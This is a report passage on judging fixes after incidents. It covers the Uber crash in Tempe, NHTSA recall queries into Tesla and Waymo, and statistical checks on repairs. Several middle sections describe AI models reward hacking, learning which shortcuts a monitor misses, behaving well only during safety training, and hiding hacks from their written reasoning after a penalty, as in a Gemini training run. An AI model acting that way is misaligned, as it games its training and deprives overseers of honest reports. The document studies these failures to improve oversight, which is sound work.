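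Elish's idea applies even when the operator is at fault, because finding an operator's real mistake can end an inquiry too early. The operator made a serious mistake in the best-known crash of a self-driving car, which makes that crash a good test of the idea.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains what the software did, second by second.

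The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Over the next few seconds, it classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Every time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

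The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently and needlessly. The operator got no alert during that second. Once it had passed, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

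The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber did this because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

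The operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on that trip looking towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably have responded in an instant. The NTSB's calculation largely answers it, since a person watching the road would have had more time than that.

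But the NTSB also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and get worse as the automation improves. Uber had done little to compensate. Its self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars, while companies such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). It filmed its operators but rarely looked at the recordings.

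Uber's own discipline records are the best evidence that another person might have failed in the same seat. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it had already applied the standard weak remedies 18 times before the crash. The true number of offenders was probably higher, because Uber usually checked the recordings only after somebody had reported a problem.

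The NTSB's statement of probable cause nevertheless begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road. It lists the company's poor risk assessment, oversight and safety culture as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Someone who read only the first sentence would blame the operator, as in Elish's crumple zone. The recommendations give a different impression, because the NTSB addressed all six to organisations: two to the federal car safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

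Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. The conviction wasn't a failed fix, because the court was deciding whether Vasquez broke the law, not how to prevent the next crash. But she was the only person convicted, and she had no say over the braking software or the number of operators in the car.

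### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later. Its changes covered far more than the operator.

| Condition before the crash | What Uber changed | Likely tier in the hospital hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| The software discarded an object's history when it reclassified the object | It keeps the history | Strong |
| The software didn't expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk | It treats this as a possibility | Strong |
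| It held off braking for a second and wouldn't brake hard just to soften a collision | Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking in both cases | Strong |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | It stays on, because Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system takes priority | Strong |
| One operator per car | Two | Intermediate |
| Supervisors rarely checked the recordings | A camera detects when the driver looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor | Intermediate |
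| The phone rule was one item in a booklet | Employees acknowledge it separately and receive more training | Weak |

The "strong" ratings are generous, since the hospital scale would put any software change in the middle tier. They do follow the reasoning behind the scale, though, because these changes work even when the operator is looking at a phone.

Uber reported that its new software, in a simulation of the crash, recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is useful, but it tests the software only on the one incident that every engineer on the project had studied. When Uber resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The car in Tempe was going 45 mph just before the crash, so the lack of extra false alarms on the loop doesn't show that the software could work without the one-second delay at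 higher speeds.

The city of Tempe also made changes. A brick pattern on the median had looked like a footpath to the place where Herzberg crossed, though four signs told people not to cross. The city added four more signs to the existing posts, a weak action, and replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on, a strong one.

### A ladder for AI fixes

The hospital hierarchy can't rank AI fixes as it stands because nearly all of them are software changes, but its underlying principle still applies. *From safety science to operational reality*, a study of national investigations in England, describes the VA hierarchy as ranking remedies by how effective they are and how much they depend on people continuing to comply. Many AI fixes also depend on the developer having correctly guessed what the next incident will look like.

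The table applies both considerations to the chatbot that named a dangerous painkiller dose for a toddler, starting with the weakest fix.

| Fix | In the painkiller case | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| User warning | A note under each answer tells parents to check doses with a pharmacist | The dangerous answer, and the need for a worried parent to read the note |
| System-prompt line | An instruction not to give dosing advice for children | The model's tendency to answer, and questions that don't mention a child |
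| Output filter | The filter blocks answers that contain a child's dose | A model that still writes them, and any wording the filter misses |
| Training on the reported cases | The company retrains the model on the parent's question with a safe answer | Variants nobody has reported, and whatever in the original training caused the fault |
| Rollback | The company returns to the previous version | Faults that version already had, and the process that approved the newer one |
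| Changed data or reward | Training stops favouring full, confident answers over a referral to a pharmacist | Models already in use, and the risk that the new reward has its own side effects |
| Release test with power to block | No version goes out if it names a dangerous dose in the test | The version now in use, and faults the test doesn't look for |
| Redesign or withdrawal of the feature | Questions about children's medicines bring up a poison helpline number and no generated answer | The same model behind the company's other products, and parents who turn to a worse source |

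This order is based on an analogy with hospitals, and nobody has measured whether higher-ranked fixes prevent more incidents. Some of the positions are debatable. A filter keeps working whatever the model does, so it may protect people better than retraining on a few cases. Rollback could rank almost anywhere. It removes a fault that arrived with the latest update, as when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but it doesn't help with a fault that has been there for years. A release test ranks high even though it repairs nothing, because it applies to every future version, including those built by people who have never heard of the incident.

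A company should usually combine several fixes. The ladder is most useful for noticing when a company has announced three or four fixes that are all near the bottom.

*Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published tests, provides some evidence on whether it helps to instruct a model not to reward hack. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, for example by writing code that satisfies the tests without solving the problem. On programming problems that were impossible to solve honestly, the instruction reduced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 37.5% to 20%, and the older Claude Opus 4.6's from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%.

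These tasks were designed to tempt the models, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. But they show that the same kind of instruction can help one model and fail with another. So a company that changes models can't assume that an old prompt line still works.

### Whether retraining reaches the variants

Training on the reported cases is the hardest of these fixes for outsiders to judge, because a model can pass a test on those cases without having learned to handle similar ones.

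The training a model needs also depends on why it failed, as with the EchoLeak weakness in Microsoft's Copilot. To tell whether a model missed a harm or recognised it and acted anyway, researchers at Anthropic look at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. If the chatbot didn't connect "twelve kilos" with a small child, more examples of children's doses described by weight might fix it. If it made the connection but answered because training rewarded full answers, those examples might not help much.

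*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that retraining can fail even when the model understands the rule. It considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule raises the agent's expected reward whenever the extra reward it brings is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty.

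Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 points on average and a forbidden shortcut earns 0.9. If a monitor catches one shortcut in five and deducts a point each time, the shortcut still earns 0.7 on average, so training favours it. If the monitor catches two in five, the shortcut's average falls to 0.5, and training then favours the honest attempt. But the model may learn which shortcuts the monitor misses, and then further training makes the system less safe.

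Baum adds that an agent that can tell safety training from ordinary work may learn to follow the rules only during safety training. His analysis of incentives is theoretical, so it shows that training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does.

Experiments in 2025 showed much the same pattern. When researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Standard safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. In other experiments, training models to cheat only on low-stakes tasks made them cheat more where the possible harm was serious. A narrow repair may therefore work only in the setting where the developer applied it, even when narrow training has spread the fault more widely.

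*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers can apparently reduce this kind of fault across a wide range of work, but an outsider can't tell from this whether a particular company's retraining after a particular incident has done so. A practical way to check is to have someone write test variants that the retraining team never sees, including some in settings unlike the one where the incident happened.

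### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Retraining can also remove the sign of a fault without removing the fault itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

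According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

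The 61% is misleading, as a rough calculation shows. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and didn't mention 11. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, the same amount of work would produce 126 at the end, of which the model would mention about 80 and leave 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

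Google also looked at a comparable run in which the part of the system that applied the penalty couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the other one. The run was small and didn't feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

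Changing the reward ranks fairly high on the ladder, but here it made matters worse because it targeted the evidence of the fault rather than the fault itself. Similarly, if the painkiller company penalised the chatbot for admitting that it was guessing a dose, the chatbot might learn to guess without admitting it, and the parent would lose the one clue that the answer was unreliable.

Models' written reasoning was an incomplete record even before anyone penalised it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. A developer who reports that a fault no longer appears in a model's reasoning should therefore also report how often it appears in the model's behaviour.

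### A checklist for judging a fix

Six questions cover most of the differences between a root-cause fix and a patch or a shift of blame. Each answer gets a score of 0, 1 or 2, with 2 the best. The table shows scores for the changes Uber had made by the time the NTSB published its report in 2019, because the public record on them is unusually full.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fix answer a named cause? | 2 | Nearly every failing that the NTSB found at Uber has a matching change |
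| Would a different person in the same seat have failed too, and if so, does the fix change more than the person? | 2 | Uber had caught 18 other operators using phones, and it changed the software, the staffing and the supervision |
| Does it cover variants? | 1 | The software expects people to cross anywhere, but Uber had tested it on public roads only at low speed on a short loop |
| Does it work without anyone's vigilance? | 1 | Emergency braking now backs up the operators, but they still have to watch the road |
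| Is it hard to switch off? | 0 | Uber could undo any of the changes by its own decision |
| Did the process that let the fault through change? | 1 | A separate safety department existed, but Uber expected its full safety management system to take four or five years |

The total is 7 out of 12. If Uber had only dismissed the operator and reminded the others about the phone rule, it would have scored 0 or 1. The individual scores matter more than the total, because a fix can have a high total and still score zero on the question that decides whether it will last. Two careful people could disagree by a point or so on several rows, so anyone who publishes a score should publish the reasons with it.

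The second question needs the most care because it is easy to answer "yes, anyone would have failed" out of sympathy. The answer should rest on evidence, such as Uber's discipline records or a trial with other people. For an AI system with no operator, the equivalent question is whether a different user, asking in good faith, would have got the same harmful result, as the grandmother did in the painkiller case.

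Before the crash, Uber had disabled the Volvo's braking and removed the second operator. Each decision made sense to the company, and nobody outside it had to agree. Its safety management system might have made such decisions harder, but Uber agreed to sell the self-driving division in December 2020, long before the system was due to be complete. The NTSB's recommendations to the federal regulator and to Arizona addressed the lack of outside approval more directly. They would have required developers to submit their safety plans to outsiders, who would check that the plans included adequate safeguards against inattentive operators.

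## Checking after deployment whether a fix worked

The checklist scores a fix on its design and on whatever testing the developer has described. To find out whether the fix worked, someone has to monitor the system once it is back in use. NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, uses a formal investigation called a recall query to check whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. It has opened recall queries into Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's driverless taxis, and in both cases the remedy was a software update.

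### How a recall works

A recall begins when a manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA. The report gives the number of vehicles affected, the events that led the company to identify the defect, and the remedy, which the company provides for free. The company then notifies the owners and sends NHTSA quarterly figures on how many vehicles it has repaired. Manufacturers often file a recall while NHTSA is investigating them. NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and can upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a potential recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

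A software repair can come before the recall. Waymo owns its taxis, and it had updated all of them three weeks before it filed its recall over school buses. Between the update and the filing, Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, emailed the company to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The filing was still useful because it put Waymo's account of the defect, its cause and the remedy on the public record, where others could compare it with what happened next.

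The quarterly figures measure only whether the fix was delivered, not whether it worked. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) defines a "remedied" vehicle as one that the company has repaired, has inspected and found not to need a repair, or has returned to inventory.

In a recall query, NHTSA investigates whether a recall repair worked. It can test repaired vehicles in its own laboratory and demand data from the manufacturer. When it wrote to Waymo in December 2025, it warned that failing to answer promptly and fully could bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. Tesla could leave the NTSB's letter unanswered for years without facing such penalties. If the remedy is inadequate, NHTSA can press for a new or wider recall.

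### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but conceded in its recall report that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA opened its recall query on 25 April 2024. Eleven days later it sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), setting out its doubts about the five-part remedy.

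| Problem | Tesla's change | NHTSA's specific doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who nudges the wheel cancels the steering but not the speed control, and may not notice | An optional setting that makes a nudge cancel both | Off by default on cars already sold; drivers can change it even while moving |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | None in particular |
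| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching it on | Closer monitoring in those first moments | Tesla later altered the sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns | None in particular |
| Drivers miss the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | None in particular |

NHTSA had also identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery road, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the steering while the speed control stayed on. The optional setting is meant to prevent that last kind of crash, so it was presumably off in those five cars.

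The agency's laboratory then compared cars with and without the remedy. It found no difference in when the warnings began if the driver-facing camera was obscured. This was a preliminary test of one condition, and the remedy may work better when the camera has a clear view. But the condition was sensible to test because a driver who wants to look at a phone has a reason to cover the camera.

The 20 crashes are harder to interpret. Tesla had remedied about 1.8 million cars by the end of March 2024, and a warning system could not be expected to prevent every crash in a fleet of that size. The relevant measure is the change in crashes per mile driven on Autopilot. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage, reported separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for any estimate Tesla had made of how many crashes each change would prevent.

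Tesla had separately released updates meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall. A drop in slippery-road crashes might therefore be due to one of those updates rather than the recall.

By the end of 2025 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those it had recalled. The share was already about 90% when NHTSA opened its query, so the agency's doubts were about cars already counted as remedied. A car also counts as remedied even if its owner has never switched on the reversible setting, so the 98.8% is weak evidence that the fix worked.

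By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA doesn't seem to have announced that it had closed or upgraded it. If NHTSA does reach a conclusion, few cars may still be running the software it examined.

### Probes that NHTSA closed

NHTSA investigated Tesla's power steering after owners of 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that the steering became unexpectedly heavy or stopped responding. According to Quartz, Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 and sent them a software update to deal with voltage irregularities and stress on circuit board components. NHTSA closed its engineering analysis in 2026, citing the recall.

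It is easier to check whether a fix worked for a steering fault than for driver inattention. Drivers notice when the wheel goes heavy, and many complain, so complaints should soon fall if the fix works. Drivers don't report that they looked at a phone for ten seconds. Still, NHTSA said it closed the steering case because a recall had taken place, and Quartz's account mentions no test of the repaired cars.

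NHTSA closed two other investigations in 2026 because the faults had done little harm. In April it ended its probe of Tesla's remote-driving feature, after several software updates, because the incidents were infrequent and minor. In July it closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Those are reasonable grounds for an agency to spend its time elsewhere, but they don't show whether the updates worked.

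NHTSA can also examine a fix before any recall. In March 2026 it upgraded its investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system. NHTSA (2026) planned to assess how well an updated system detects when camera visibility is poor, how many cars had received the update, and whether six recent incidents were related.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus, is extended. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo taxi with no human operator stopped for such a bus in Atlanta, then drove around its front and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rated the likelihood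 of earlier, similar incidents as high.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from impeding priority vehicles such as buses, which Waymo says had not caused this problem before. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way. The car then drove past the stop arm to get out of the way.

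Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in such passings. On 30 October the company decided on a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule, and installed it on its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The updated software would no longer prioritize getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it.

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo assured the Austin Independent School District in Texas by letter that software updates were in place to resolve the problem, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district replied on 20 November that its buses had recorded 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road.

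The school district demanded that Waymo stop driving in the early morning and late afternoon on school days. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. On 1 December, another Waymo taxi passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. Waymo filed the software recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles, and reported that the fault had caused no collisions.

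Waymo handled two later faults more cautiously. After finding that its cars might drive into floodwater, it tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA treated these restrictions as an interim remedy and asked for a description of the final one. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Stopping its taxis in Austin while children were travelling to and from school would have been a similar precaution.

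On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the rollout ended, a Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus picking up students in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the taxi. The NTSB intends to issue recommendations, but in November 2026 it was still investigating and had not published a probable cause.

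Austin had counted 24 illegal school bus passings by Waymo vehicles by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 vehicles. That is nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

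Waymo replied that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

### What the November hotfix could reach

The hotfix may have worked as Waymo designed it to and still left several ways for a taxi to pass a stopped bus.

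| Condition | Could the hotfix reach it? |
|---|---|
| The software puts getting out of a bus's way ahead of staying stopped | Yes, this is what it changed |
| The software wrongly predicts what the bus will do | Apparently not; Waymo reported new priorities and unspecified "enhancements", but no correction to the predictions |
| A remote assistant gives the car a wrong answer | No |
| Release testing approves an update that makes cars pass stopped buses | No; Waymo's recall report does not mention any change to its testing |

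The passing on 12 January belongs in the third row, at least on the evidence so far. The NTSB's preliminary account isn't enough to blame the assistant, because it doesn't explain what the assistant could see or why a one-word answer was enough to send the car past a stop arm. If another assistant shown the same pictures might have answered the same way, retraining one employee wouldn't fix much. NHTSA had asked about this weakness almost six weeks earlier. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and how the company designs the screens its assistants use.

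The impeding fault seems never to have explained all the passings. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to that fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. By 5 December, the Austin district alone had issued 20, according to The Washington Times (2025). Waymo seems to have either attributed at least eight of these to something else or not yet classified them.

Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reported that, after the December incident, the district's police concluded that the programming changes had not resolved the problem. They were right about the outcome that matters for children's safety, but engineers also need to know whether the original fault survived the hotfix or a different one had been there all along, because the next repair depends on it. NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software version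 and the involvement of remote assistance in every incident, which should help distinguish the two.

### Whether the passings became rarer

Austin's figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Cameras on all 519 district buses had been recording illegal passings since 2024, according to School Transportation News, so the chance of catching one should have stayed about the same throughout. Hoodline's *Austin ISD Video Shows Waymo Passing Stopped School Buses* (2025) reported that classes began on 19 August. The table counts every weekday as a school day except Labor Day, a week at Thanksgiving and two weeks at Christmas, so its day counts are approximate.

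| Period | School days | Passings | Passings per school day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November | 56 | 14 | 0.25 |
| 6 to 20 November | 11 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 21 November to mid-January | 24 | 5 | 0.21 |

The middle row is weak evidence that the fix failed, even though the rate nearly doubled just after Waymo said the problem was solved. At the earlier rate, we would expect an average of 2.75 passings in 11 school days, and five or more would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Waymo was also installing the update until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may have been running the old software. A fair comparison would leave out the rollout period or, better, sort the incidents by the software version each car was running.

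The last row is the better test of the hotfix, and its rate is only slightly below the original. Education Week (2026) gives the January total as 23 instead of 24, which would make the last rate 0.17. The numbers are too small for either rate to be strong evidence. Even if the hotfix had halved the true rate, the most likely result over 24 days would have been about three passings, and three or fewer would happen 15% of the time with no improvement.

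The first row may also understate the faulty release's effect, because it counts from August and the release reached most cars only in mid-September. If all 14 early passings happened after 15 September, the rate while the fault was active was 14 in 38 days, or 0.37 a day. The later rate of 0.21 would then be a fall of over 40%. The dates of the individual passings would show which baseline is right, and the district sent Waymo a list of them with its letter.

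Fleet size also matters, because more taxis meet more buses. The number of Waymo cars in Austin in each period isn't public. If it had grown by half between the first period and the last, the same five passings would mean the rate per car had fallen by about 44%, compared with 17% for the fleet as a whole. The number of cars is also a poor substitute for the number of times a car met a stopped bus, since a taxi parked at an airport all morning meets none. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of these encounters for every vehicle.

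NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the hotfix needs the same care. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished rolling out the hotfix, and up to 36 school weeks then passed before NHTSA opened its query. If incidents were counted over that whole time, a hotfix that cut the weekly rate by 70% would still leave more incidents after it than before. The finding is good evidence that the problem continued, but not that the hotfix had no effect.

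Companies also tend to act just after a bad spell, which makes fixes look better than they are. At 0.25 passings a day, an average school week has 1.25, but about one week in eight has three or more by chance. If a company changed something after each such week, the following week would usually be quieter even if the change did nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. Comparing the period after a fix with a long stretch before it, including the quiet weeks, avoids this problem.

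### How long a quiet period has to be

Before the rollout, Waymo taxis passed Austin school buses at a rate of 0.25 a school day. It would take at least 12 school days without a passing to say, with the usual 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all. At the old rate, three passings would be expected in that time, and if incidents happen independently, the chance of seeing none is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. The next passing came no later than 1 December, about the fifth school day after the rollout.

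The calculation gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If a system has had no failures in *n* trials, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The trials can be days, miles, bus encounters or test questions. After 12 clear days, the upper limit is 3/12, or 0.25 a day, the same as the old rate. Showing that the rate was below 0.05 a day, or one passing every four school weeks, would take 60 clear days, about a third of a school year.

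The test is still useful after one failure, but the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so 60 days with one passing would show only that the rate was below 0.08 a day. The rule also assumes that failures are independent. If most of the passings happened at one bus stop, and roadworks closed that street for a month, a month without any would be much weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March looks strong by this standard. There were about 100 school days between the start of April and the opening of the recall query. At the winter rate of 0.21 a day, there would have been about 21 passings in Austin alone. Zero passings over that period would put the upper limit on the rate, by the rule of three, at 0.03 a day, a seventh of the winter rate.

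But school districts or the police decide whether to issue a citation, and a passing can happen without one. Nobody outside Waymo seems to have checked the claim. If it is true and enforcement hasn't changed, Waymo has probably fixed most of the problem. The improvement would then be due mainly to something Waymo did after January, because passings were still happening at nearly the old rate two months after the hotfix. Waymo's brief statement doesn't identify what that was, so another developer with a similar fault couldn't learn from it.

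### Checking a fix to a chatbot or an agent

A chatbot's developer can ask the old and new versions the same questions. For the chatbot that named a dangerous painkiller dose for a toddler, a tester might write 1,000 variants of the parent's question. Some would give the child's weight instead of age, some would use a brand name, and others would come late in a long conversation about something else. The people repairing the model shouldn't see these variants. Both versions would then answer every variant, preferably several times.

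Comparing the answers question by question shows more than two overall scores would. With one answer per question, an invented result might look like this:

| | New version safe | New version dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 958 | 2 |
| Old version dangerous | 32 | 8 |

The failure rate has fallen from 4% to 1%. The old version alone got 32 questions wrong and the new version alone got 2 wrong, a split far too lopsided to be luck. The eight questions both versions got wrong show where the fix fell short. The two new failures may be chance, or the fix may have introduced a fault, so someone should ask those questions again many times.

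The tester should also report results by type of question. If 450 variants in English produced no dangerous answers and 50 in Spanish produced ten, the overall rate would be 2%, but one in five Spanish answers would give a dangerous dose. The test set should also include questions the chatbot ought to answer, such as what to do after an overdose. Otherwise a version that refused to discuss medicine at all would get a perfect score.

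Testing before release can't rule out rare failures in a widely used product, so the developer also has to monitor real use. A clean run of 300 variants puts the failure rate below 1%. If parents ask 100,000 such questions a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower the upper limit to one dangerous answer a month, a tester would need about 300,000 clean answers to questions like the ones parents ask.

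To check whether a fix worked, a developer needs to know the rate of failures per relevant conversation. Suppose users report ten dangerous doses a month both before and after the fix, while the number of questions about children's medicines doubles. The reported rate has halved. But if the first incident was in the news, parents may also have become quicker to report, so the true rate may have fallen by more than half. The developer can avoid relying on reports by checking a random sample of relevant conversations itself, although this means reading or automatically screening private chats about sick children.

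For an agent that acts on a user's behalf, the test has to include the agent's surroundings and any person who approves its actions. The Austin taxi stopped and asked for help, but the reply it got was wrong. A shopping agent that asks "Is this the right item?" has the same weakness if users tap "yes" without looking. Developers who tested only the agent would record the question as safe behaviour. To measure how often mistakes get through, they would need to test it with real users and some deliberately wrong items.

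The developer should also rerun these tests after every later update to catch old faults that return, a practice programmers call regression testing. Waymo's case shows why the tests can't be limited to updates that seem relevant. The August release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, but the problem appeared in an existing feature. A test that put the car behind a stopped school bus might have caught it, regardless of the update's purpose. Test questions need replacing from time to time because old ones leak into training data.

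A developer that releases a fix gradually can also compare the old and new versions while both are in use. While Waymo was installing its hotfix, cars with the old and new software were on the road during the same two weeks. If the company had chosen at random which cars to update first, it could have compared the two groups in the same traffic, recorded by the same cameras. In Austin this would probably have produced too little data, since only two or three passings were expected in that time. The developer of a chatbot with millions of users could get an answer within hours. But it would be knowingly leaving some of them with the faulty version, which is hard to defend when the fault is recommending a dangerous dose for a child.

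## Applying the tests to AI companies' own incident reports

NHTSA could order Waymo to hand over data on every school bus its robotaxis encountered. Chatbot developers seldom face a regulator with that power, so outsiders usually have to judge a fix from what the company chooses to publish, and companies often publish nothing.

The best count comes from Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*. They downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, mostly press articles. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged some reports as "responses", a label meant for official public statements by the system's developer or deployer. The editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. The researchers reviewed all 638 reports on those incidents and concluded that only five of the 163 deserved the label. The rest recorded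 the reactions of other people, such as victims and legislators, or the company's replies to questions from a journalist or regulator.

The five official statements included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began tweeting racist remarks within a day of its launch, and a Google statement about historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini. The companies said they intended to improve, but they published nothing about what they had learned or would do differently. One of the few tagged reports that described a change was about Detroit's police, who revised how they use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

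Companies often shifted blame in remarks they made only when asked. For example, a sepsis prediction program made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, and the developer's spokesperson answered that customers could tailor the program to their own practice. Hospitals could adjust it, but they had presumably bought it based on the advertised figures.

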